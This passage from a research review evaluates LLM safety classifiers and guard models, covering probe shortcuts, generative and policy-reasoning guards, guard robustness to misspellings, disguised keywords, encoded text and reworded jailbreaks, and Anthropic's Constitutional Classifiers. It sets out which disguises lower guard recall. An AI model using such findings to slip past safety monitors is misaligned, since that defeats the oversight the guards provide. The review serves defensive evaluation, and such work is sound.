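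Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Eight of the 14 Llama features whose weight depended on one dataset could be found by checking whether they were about equally common in harmful and harmless prompts. The other six looked like good signs of harm by that check. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

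Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a surface cue, though. A feature for attempts to extract a password would be legitimate evidence of harm, but it might lose most of its weight without Mosscap because few other prompts ask for passwords. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap. Checking which texts activate them would help distinguish features for password requests from features for Mosscap's fixed system prompt.

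These features also don't seem to explain the gap on their own. Removing all 14 changed the average AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, because the probe could use other features instead. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven repairs that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier work across datasets. The table groups them and shows how each changed overall accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points. All except the last were tested on Llama.

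| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Projecting out directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from large datasets less weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switching off dataset-dependent features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

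Adversarial training here means training a second classifier to guess which dataset an example came from, and training the main classifier to make that guess fail, so that the main classifier's internal representation carries less information about the source. It doesn't involve training on disguised prompts. The gain was small on average but varied widely between datasets, and Fomin didn't find settings that worked reliably across training runs.

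Projection finds the 16 directions in the hidden states that best identify the dataset and removes them before training the probe. Its effect also varied by dataset, raising accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the removed directions must have contained information about harm. Fomin concludes that information about harm partly overlaps with information about the dataset.

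Eleven of the datasets in this collection have only one label, so even a perfect measure of harm would help distinguish AdvBench from Enron. A method that removes everything that distinguishes the datasets will therefore also remove some information about harm. A fairer version would remove only the directions that distinguish datasets with the same label, such as Enron and Dolly.

### Whether better training is enough

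All of these probes are simple, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs on narrow data, so better training might solve much of the problem. The language models clearly contain some of the necessary information. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models correctly classified between 96.5% and 100% of the prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly.

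More varied training data seems to help. With Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues' better probe caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, and wrongly flagged 14.0% of Dolly. Fomin's probes for the same model caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, and flagged only 0.4% of Dolly, again without training on the dataset being tested. But AdvBench and HarmBench are closely related, and each stayed in the training data when the other was held out. When Fomin held out both at once, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

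*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained separate probes for different types of harm and used the highest score. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method detected unfamiliar HarmBench prompts well at the middle layers, but it did much worse on a Qwen model. The harmless test prompts were school mathematics problems, which are so unlike harmful requests that classifying them as harmless is weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

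*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the best test of better training data. Kale and Vishwanath used six open models and the AgentDojo benchmark to study probes that check the tool outputs an AI agent reads. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in attacked conversations, so position and length largely predict the label. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

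To remove these cues, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example for each attack in their main template: the same point in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added attacks without the formatting and every step of the conversations that contained no injection. The table gives medians over the six models for a standard probe and the new one, both in applications seen during training and in new ones.

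| Share flagged | Seen: standard | Seen: new probe | New: standard | New: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without its formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false positives fell sharply, and the probe still caught nearly all the attacks. The new probe also used a somewhat different classifier, but that explains only a small part of the improvement. With the old data, the new classifier still flagged 59% of the examples without an injection and 95% of the harmless notices.

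The result is less clear in new applications, where the probe missed many more attacks that had no formatting. Part of the fall in false positives there comes from lower scores overall. With the same classifier, the new data raised the AUC for distinguishing attacks from the same point without an injection. The AUC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92 in new applications, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 in familiar ones.

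How the two probes compare also depends on how the threshold is set. Kale and Vishwanath tested them on attacks that had fooled the agent. With a threshold that flags 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of these attacks and the new probe caught 74%. With a threshold taken from the training applications, the two were nearly equal, at 80% and 82%.

The repair also works best on the formatting it was trained on. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack templates, the new probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% of those in the original template. The repair for "ignore" in injection detectors had a similar limit.

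Changing how the probe uses the language model can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user gets the same answer as before. With each dataset held out in turn, average AUC over nine datasets with harmful prompts rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen.

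Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign", so the gain is hard to explain as a reaction to alarming words in the instruction. But at a strict threshold, where 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, the meaningful labels raised Llama's average recall by 19.6 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. Even with the meaningful labels, recall was only 44.8% on HarmBench and 30.5% on deepset, a set of prompt injections. David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

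Using hidden states from all the tokens instead of one also helped. For Llama, average AUC without an added instruction was 0.898 with a single token and between 0.920 and 0.934 with four ways of combining tokens. The best combination with an added instruction reached 0.958. That figure is probably a little too high because it was the best of many on the same test data, but all four methods improved on using a single token.

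So the failures that Wang and colleagues found are not inherent to probes, and some companies already use probes successfully in deployed systems. But better training has so far worked much more reliably on familiar data than on new data. A stronger test would add matched harmless examples to Fomin's collection, such as ordinary questions under Mosscap's password prompt and harmless emails in LLMail's layout, then hold out each dataset again. If the gap between familiar and new data narrowed, dataset format was probably a large part of the cause. If it didn't, the probes would need to learn more about harm itself.

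## Changing the kind of classifier

The classifiers discussed so far learn to predict a label from a text, and a cue that predicts the label is as useful for that task as the text's meaning. Most of the repairs change the training data, but two other designs change the task. A generative classifier learns separate descriptions of harmful and harmless texts, then compares how well each fits a new text. A policy-reasoning guard takes a written set of rules along with the text and reasons about whether the text breaks them.

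### Comparing two explanations of the same text

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), Li, Kumar and Pathak argue that classifiers learn shortcuts because ordinary training has little left to correct once they find a good cue. A classifier with such a cue gets most training examples right with high confidence, so those examples hardly change its weights and do little to make it learn what the texts mean. A generative classifier instead learns how probable each text is given its label. It has to predict every word, and those predictions can always improve, so training still has something to correct.

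To classify a new text *x*, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(harmful | *x*) = P(*x* | harmful) · P(harmful) / [P(*x* | harmful) · P(harmful) + P(*x* | harmless) · P(harmless)]

Take the prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" and suppose that only three words differ in probability between the two labels.

| Word | Probability if harmful | Probability if harmless | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.020 | 0.005 | 4 |
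| Python | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1/8 |
| process | 0.100 | 0.300 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 4 × 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the prompt is six times as probable under "harmless" as under "harmful". If half of all prompts are harmful, the probability of harm is 1/7, or 14%. If "person" replaces "Python process" and is three times as probable in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, the ratio is 12 and the probability of harm is 92%.

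"Kill" still counts toward harm here, but the other words outweigh it. If the training data made "kill" 100 times as probable in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, the Python question would score 81%. The naive Bayes classifiers in the previous section are also generative, and they only count words, so a generative design doesn't rule out shortcuts.

There is controlled evidence that changing the kind of classifier can reduce reliance on single surface cues. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained the same small language model from scratch on CivilComments in three ways. The last row of the table shows a separate discriminative model, which they trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments.

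| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the text given the label (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Separate model, balanced labels | 90.1% | 58.1% |

The second row shows that learning to predict text helps only if the label comes first. The generative version gained almost 26 points on the worst group but lost nearly 12 points of overall accuracy. Balancing the labels came within about three points of it on the worst group and lost almost no overall accuracy. Part of the generative gain may come from a shift in threshold. The generative version picks the label that makes the text more probable and ignores how rare toxic comments are, so it probably flags more comments.

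Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, found a less favorable result with random noise on nine text datasets. They deleted words at random until F1 fell by 10%. For the largest models, they had to delete 51.1% of the words with an ordinary classifier and 37.8% with a left-to-right generative one. The figure for a diffusion model was 54.4%, but that model predicted a hidden label instead of comparing the text under two labels. Random noise isn't a misleading cue, so these results are weak evidence about shortcuts.

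### LLaDA-Guard

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, a generative guard model built from LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. Most language models write from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is trained on texts with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write something new, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

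LLaDA-Guard uses the gap filling to judge a prompt:

1. Add the label "unsafe" to the prompt and hide about 15% of the prompt's tokens at random.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, and scale the sum to the length of the prompt.
3. Do this for three random selections and take the average.
4. Repeat the process with the label "safe".
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

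The result estimates

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means "unsafe". In the Python example, the score would be log(1/6), or −1.79. To judge a response, the guard hides only tokens in the response and leaves the prompt visible. Three independent selections of 15% cover about 39% of the tokens on average, so the guard doesn't score every token for a single verdict, although the unscored tokens still serve as context.

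Lek and colleagues argue that this design makes the model account for the full text. Their training objective only partly supports that, because one part rewards the model for filling gaps well under the correct label, but the other is an ordinary classification loss on the score, which the model could lower by relying on a few telltale words. The 40,000 training examples also come from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, so they probably contain some of the same cues as before. An obvious test would be to add a refusal phrase to a harmful answer, but none of the published diagnostics does this.

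### Three diagnostics

The first diagnostic tests whether position acts as a cue. Most guard models process each token using only earlier tokens and produce the verdict last, which may give some positions more influence than others. Lek and colleagues put the decisive passage at the beginning, middle or end of a prompt and added increasing amounts of harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its best wherever the passage appeared, while several other guards did much worse when the passage came early in a long prompt. The paper reports these results only as curves scaled to each guard's best F1, so they show how stable each guard's performance is but not how accurate the guard is.

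LLaDA processes text in both directions, which could explain this stability even if the generative scoring contributes nothing. LeanGuard, a small classifier that Na (2026) presents in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, also processes text in both directions but predicts the label directly. Running LeanGuard on the same test would help separate the effect of bidirectional processing from that of generative scoring.

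For the second diagnostic, Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and plotted the probability of "unsafe" after each step, again presenting the results as curves. Other guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more gradually.

A sudden jump isn't necessarily a mistake, because one word can determine what a request means. Smooth curves can also come from lower confidence, since temperature scaling would flatten the jumps without changing any verdict. On the complete XSTest prompts, WildGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard had F1 scores of 94.6% and 90.8%, compared with 88.8% for LLaDA-Guard. A more informative measure would be how often a guard flags the first half of a harmless prompt but then clears the full prompt.

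In the third diagnostic, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe prompt. The guards had to judge only the response, so the verdict should stay the same. The third column below shows how many percentage points the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose with the unsafe prompt. PHTest is a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Guard model | Average F1, six datasets | Rise with unsafe prompt | PHTest prompts flagged |
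|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9% | 6.0 | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.8% | 30.8 | 23.0% |
| NemoGuard | 83.2% | 0.4 | 19.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 42.4 | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1% | 20.8 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.8% | 13.2 | 6.8% |

(The size of Qwen3Guard in the response test isn't stated.)

LLaDA-Guard clearly depends less on the prompt than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. But NemoGuard, an ordinary guard that outputs a verdict, depends on it even less. ShieldGemma showed no rise, and both it and NemoGuard use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Clearer instructions may therefore fix this problem without a new kind of classifier.

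The F1 scores of the top guards are very close, and Qwen3Guard ranks harmful texts slightly better than LLaDA-Guard across all thresholds. LLaDA-Guard is more distinctive for its calibration, with an average expected calibration error of 0.088, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for Qwen3Guard 8B.

An ordinary guard can score its verdict in one pass through the model, while LLaDA-Guard needs six because it uses three selections of hidden tokens for each of two labels. The passes can run in parallel, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they may require a lot of computation in systems with heavy traffic.

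Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict word directly, using the same weights. Average F1 on five datasets was 79.2% with direct prediction and 83.3% with generative scoring. The gain on XSTest was only 0.2 points. The comparison controls for the base model and training data, but it favors generative scoring because the weights had been trained for it. They report the comparison only for accuracy, so it is unclear whether generative scoring caused any of the results in the three diagnostics. Training a second LLaDA model to predict verdicts from the same examples, then repeating the diagnostics, would answer that.

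### Reading the policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that ordinary classifiers never see the policy behind their labels. They have to infer it from what the harmful examples have in common, which can include surface cues. Gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the developer's written policy along with the text to classify, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

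The two released versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, follow the approach of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the scores below. In the multi-policy test, the model judges each text under several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if every verdict is right.

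| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The ordinary gpt-oss models can also reason, so the improvement over them comes from the additional training. These scores don't measure what reasoning contributes, and none of the tests adds or removes a surface cue.

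OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. For some topics, including biology, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select the texts that Safety Reasoner reviews. These classifiers are tuned for high recall, but if a surface cue makes one of them miss a harmful text, Safety Reasoner never receives it.

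### Whether reasoning reduces reliance on cues

The most direct test comes from Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*. They took texts that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted only that rule from the policy. The texts still look as suspicious as before, but the correct verdict is now "safe". They also reordered the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict.

| Guard | Verdict correctly changes to "safe" | Same verdict after reordering |
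|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 64% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 82% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | – | 65.7% |

Reasoning helped Qwen on both tests, though the first comparison may not be perfectly matched. Qwen caught far fewer violations without reasoning, so the two rates could be based on different texts. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, usually kept its "unsafe" verdict after the rule was removed. Its accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the rules were reordered. Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that its training weakened an ability that general models retain.

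Their own guard, LPG, reasons in ten internal steps that it never turns into words. A model trained on the same data without those steps got 68.1% of verdicts right on a test that includes reordered and deleted rules. LPG got 72.2%, and a version that wrote out its reasoning got about 73.1%. This comparison is better controlled than the one with DynaGuard, and it suggests that the internal steps have a real but modest benefit. LPG took 0.87 seconds per text, and the version that wrote out its reasoning took nearly five times as long.

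Training data can encourage the same behavior. *SingGuard* (2026), a report from Ant Group, describes a guard trained on the same content under different rules, with the label changed whenever a rule changed the correct verdict. Its accuracy under changing rules was 74.2% when it reasoned through each rule, compared with 64.7% for a general Qwen model. But the two differed in both training and reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed to training alone.

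Reasoning seems to matter less when the definition of harm is fixed. Na trained the same Llama model on GuardReasoner's data with and without the written reasoning, and average F1 was 81.35% with it and 81.42% without it. Regenerating the reasoning changed only about 5% of verdicts, and a probe on the model's hidden states gave about the same probability of harm early in the reasoning as at the end. The model apparently reached its verdict before reasoning, in which case the reasoning would usually not correct a verdict based on a surface cue. This would fit GuardReasoner's remaining sensitivity to refusal phrases, but Na tested accuracy and errors in the training labels, not surface cues.

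*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested a cue more directly by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the guard's input. Many AI systems retrieve such passages to help answer questions. Across five guards, the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on harmful prompts, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On harmless prompts, most of the changes were corrections. In both cases most changes were toward "safe", so the guards may treat encyclopedic text as a sign of safety.

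She and colleagues then raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, which reduced the share of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for responses. The model already reasons at the low setting, so the test shows that extra reasoning adds little but doesn't measure the effect of reasoning itself. They tested the general gpt-oss model, so the idea that gpt-oss-safeguard depends less on cues because it reads a policy is still inferred from its design. Repeating the test on gpt-oss-safeguard, and deleting rules from its policy as Li, Zhao and Xiao did, would show whether this is true.

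## Guard models compared on altered text and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Most tests so far change one cue and check a few classifiers. Broader evaluations compare ten or more guard models on prompts altered in several ways, or on jailbreaks the models have probably not seen. Most models miss far more harmful content in such prompts, though only part of the increase is clearly due to shortcuts.

### Four kinds of altered text

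Bassani and Sanchez (2025) ran one of the widest of these evaluations at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested 13 guard models and two configurations of Mistral 7B, a general language model, on 100 very harmful English prompts from the public SimpleSafetyTests collection and 100 harmless prompts as a control. They altered the prompts in four broad ways: misspellings, disguised keywords, indirect wording and encoded text.

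The table averages their published rates over all versions of each kind. It lists IBM's four Granite Guardian models separately because they reacted very differently from the other 11.

| Kind of text | Recall: all 15 | Recall: Granite Guardian | Recall: other 11 | Harmless flagged: Granite Guardian | Harmless flagged: other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 99% | 91% | 2% | 0% |
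| Misspellings | 83% | 99% | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Disguised keywords | 82% | 99% | 76% | 42% | 6% |
| Indirect wording | 70% | 94% | 61% | – | – |
| Encoded text | 30% | 64% | 18% | 61% | 18% |

Granite Guardian held up best when measured by recall alone. But it also flagged many harmless prompts when they contained misspellings or disguised keywords, while flagging hardly any of the same prompts in normal spelling. It seems to treat irregular text as a sign of harm. That is defensible for disguised keywords, which people rarely use in harmless requests, but misspellings are common in ordinary messages.

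The larger Llama Guard 3 probably did best on prompts with misspellings or disguised keywords, counting both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. It caught 91% of the harmful prompts of each kind and wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless prompts with misspellings and 5% of those with disguised keywords. On encoded text, both groups of models flagged harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones, so their recall there is almost no evidence of whether they understood the request.

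Indirect wording is the most useful of the four for finding shortcuts because it works as a paraphrase test. Bassani and Sanchez wrote the indirect versions themselves, since automatic rewording often changed the meaning. On these, the larger Llama Guard 3, by far the most downloaded guard model in early 2025, fell from 99% to 68%. The drop is consistent with reliance on keywords, but an indirect request can also be harder to understand.

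Granite Guardian's 94% on indirect wording is hard to interpret because there were no harmless prompts with indirect wording for comparison. The model's reaction to irregular spelling can't explain the result, but it might also react to euphemism. With 100 prompts, a recall of 70% for a single model has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### Size and training data

Model size doesn't explain which models held up. The test includes four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same series, and the scores in each pair differed by no more than four points on indirect wording. For example, ShieldGemma caught 49% with two billion parameters and 51% with nine billion.

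Training probably matters more. Meta's original Llama Guard and NVIDIA's two versions, Permissive and Defensive, all started from the same Llama 2 model, but they caught 52%, 66% and 79% of the indirectly worded prompts, respectively. Their order was the same on unaltered prompts, where they caught 86%, 94% and 100%, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to flag more.

Training on jailbreaks doesn't seem to be enough to make a guard model reliable on indirectly worded prompts. According to their developers, Granite Guardian and an academic model called MD-Judge had both seen jailbreaks in training, but MD-Judge caught only 61% of these prompts. Mistral 7B, the general model it was built from, caught 62% or 64%, depending on its instructions. Developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell why Granite Guardian performed differently.

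### Two meanings of jailbreak transfer

Bassani and Sanchez's results are relevant to two kinds of transfer. A jailbreak transfers if it was written for one AI system and works on another, while detection transfers if a classifier trained on some kinds of jailbreak also catches others.

They put their prompts into 84 published jailbreaks that people had written for chatbots. Average recall was 87%, so these jailbreaks transferred to the guard models only to a limited extent. This average overstates protection against attackers who adapt, because for nine of the 15 models, every harmful request got through in at least one of the 84 versions.

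The models also flagged 32% of the harmless requests placed in the same jailbreaks. MD-Judge flagged nearly all the harmful requests but also 89% of the harmless ones, so it was mostly detecting the jailbreak. Flagging these harmless requests may be correct under some policies, because an operator may want to block any attempt to override the system's rules, and some jailbreaks also contain harmful text.

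Bassani and Sanchez reworded another published jailbreak, keeping its logic, to test how well guard models detect a less familiar attack. The table gives averages over five versions.

| Models | Recall, published wording | Recall, new wording | Harmless requests flagged, published wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (4) | over 99% | 58% | 92% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 75% | 19% | 0% |
| Other models (9) | 61% | 13% | 3% |

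They conclude that Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have seen this jailbreak, or similar ones, in training. The drop in recall is weak evidence for that, because recall fell by about as much for the other nine models. The new wording may be harder for every model.

The harmless requests are more informative. Granite Guardian flagged almost all of them in the jailbreak's published wording, so it had probably learned to recognize the format. ShieldGemma flagged none, and it caught about as many harmful requests with the jailbreak as without it, so there is no sign that it used the format as a cue.

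### Public prompts and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Every model with published figures for both sets was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, and the largest drop, to 33.8% on the new ones.

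Comparing accuracy across the two sets is unfair because they contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore have much lower accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so recall on each set can be estimated. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

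| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
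| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Recall fell sharply for the first three models in the table. The larger Llama Guard 3 had about equally low recall on both sets, although it seems to lose 26 points of accuracy.

Granite Guardian 3.2 does not seem to be a better choice against new attacks, although Young suggests that it may be, given that its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. It recognized only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and handled only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. It also often failed to give a verdict, and in 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

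Young also changed the instructions given to five of the guards. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands meaning. But Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts, so being insensitive to the wording of its instructions evidently didn't help it recognize unfamiliar harm.

### Why a drop doesn't prove a shortcut

A guard that relies on stock phrases from known jailbreaks will miss jailbreaks that don't contain them, which could explain a drop like Qwen3Guard's. The guard may also have memorized public prompts from its training data, or the new prompts may be harder. Many of Young's have a plausible innocent reading, so even a guard that understood every word might need to know who was asking.

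The new prompts may also fall outside the guard's policy. Young reports very high agreement between the people who labeled them, but that only shows that the labelers shared a definition of harm. A guard trained on a narrower list of harms could be correct, under its own policy, to allow some of these prompts. Familiar jailbreaks can have the same problem, because some that people share online contain no harmful request. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) had to add requests to such prompts before using them.

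Piet and colleagues' own experiment helps to distinguish whether a detector misses newer jailbreaks because its rule is outdated or because the task has become harder. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

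The later jailbreaks therefore weren't too hard for this kind of classifier. The first detector had learned a rule that fitted them less well. The retrained detector could still rely on surface cues, such as the stock phrases of newer jailbreaks. Testing it on harmless requests that contain those phrases would help show whether it does.

A drop from 99.8% to 94.5% is also far smaller than Young found for Qwen3Guard. Piet and colleagues studied reusable jailbreaks that people wrote and shared. These changed slowly, and the study assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. Retraining a detector on its own verdicts works only while it still recognizes most new jailbreaks. If it labels an entirely new kind of jailbreak harmless, the next round of training will reinforce the mistake.

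### Current rankings

In 2026, Artificial Analysis compared current guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of them. It ran each model on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and reported both recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed. Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for every use. A clinical tool might accept more false positives than a creative writing tool would, to avoid missing harm.

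*Shieldstral 1.0 3B* gives F1 scores on prompts for Mistral's new guard model and five others. The average F1 scores across Mistral's text benchmarks in the last column are from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

| Guard model | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Average, text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 88.1% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.3% | 79.8% | 84.9% |
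| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.2% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 84.4% | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.3% | 51.0% | 69.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 46.0% | 62.4% | 54.7% |

The top four models are within two points of each other on average, and their order changes from one benchmark to the next. ShieldGemma's low score may partly reflect its policy, which covers only four categories of harm. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), who compared 14 guard models on 79,331 samples, instead treat recall as the critical measure because they consider missing harm the greater risk. However, recall alone does not measure over-blocking.

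Scores on unaltered text can also make guards look more alike than they are. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, nine models caught 97% to 100% of the unaltered harmful prompts, but 61% to 97% of the indirectly worded versions. As Young notes, harmful prompts in public benchmarks tend to use explicit, alarming words, which favors guards that rely on those words.

It's unclear how well the newest guard models handle altered text. Bassani and Sanchez's test predates most of the models in the last table, and Mistral warns that encoded or otherwise obscured text can make Shieldstral less reliable but gives no figures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces an index with an adversarial test and matched harmless requests, but the index doesn't rank guard models. It measures whether AI models refuse harmful requests, and Artificial Analysis runs the open-weight ones without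 a separate safety classifier.

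## Training on many disguises at once: Constitutional Classifiers

Guard models that miss disguised requests might do better if they were trained on many more of them. Adding deliberately difficult variants of examples to the training data is called adversarial augmentation. It can backfire, as it did when training an injection detector on attacks in new formats made it flag more harmless sentences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used adversarial augmentation on a large scale in classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

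### From written rules to training data

The method starts with a constitution, which is a written list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals, for example, and allows high-school chemistry. The rest of the process turns this list into training data:

1. A language model trained to answer everything writes prompts for each category on the list, along with responses. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
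2. The pipeline varies these examples while keeping their meaning. It translates and paraphrases them, changes the system prompt, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones. The pipeline keeps only those that get a real answer to the harmful question.
4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and responses.
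5. They train one language model on this data as an input classifier and another as an output classifier. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The filter in the third step matters because many generated jailbreaks led to answers that had little to do with the question, and training on those made the classifiers worse.

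The harmless side of the constitution covers three kinds of request that the chemical weapons classifier should pass: harmless chemistry, harmless requests about other subjects, and harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The first kind teaches the classifier that chemical vocabulary alone isn't a sign of a weapon, and the third teaches it that an alarming request alone isn't one either. This resembles the fix for "ignore" in injection detectors, but the counterexamples come from a list of topics instead of a list of words.

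Including these examples also improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40% compared with using only the general pool of harmless text, and leaving out any one of the three parts made the classifiers worse. The examples probably help because a classifier that gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions needs a high threshold to avoid flagging them, and it then misses more attacks.

### When a disguise becomes a cue

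Augmentation weakens a shortcut only if the disguise is about equally common in harmful and harmless examples. For instance, a developer who has 1,000 examples of each kind and translates some into French would need to translate about as many harmful examples as harmless ones.

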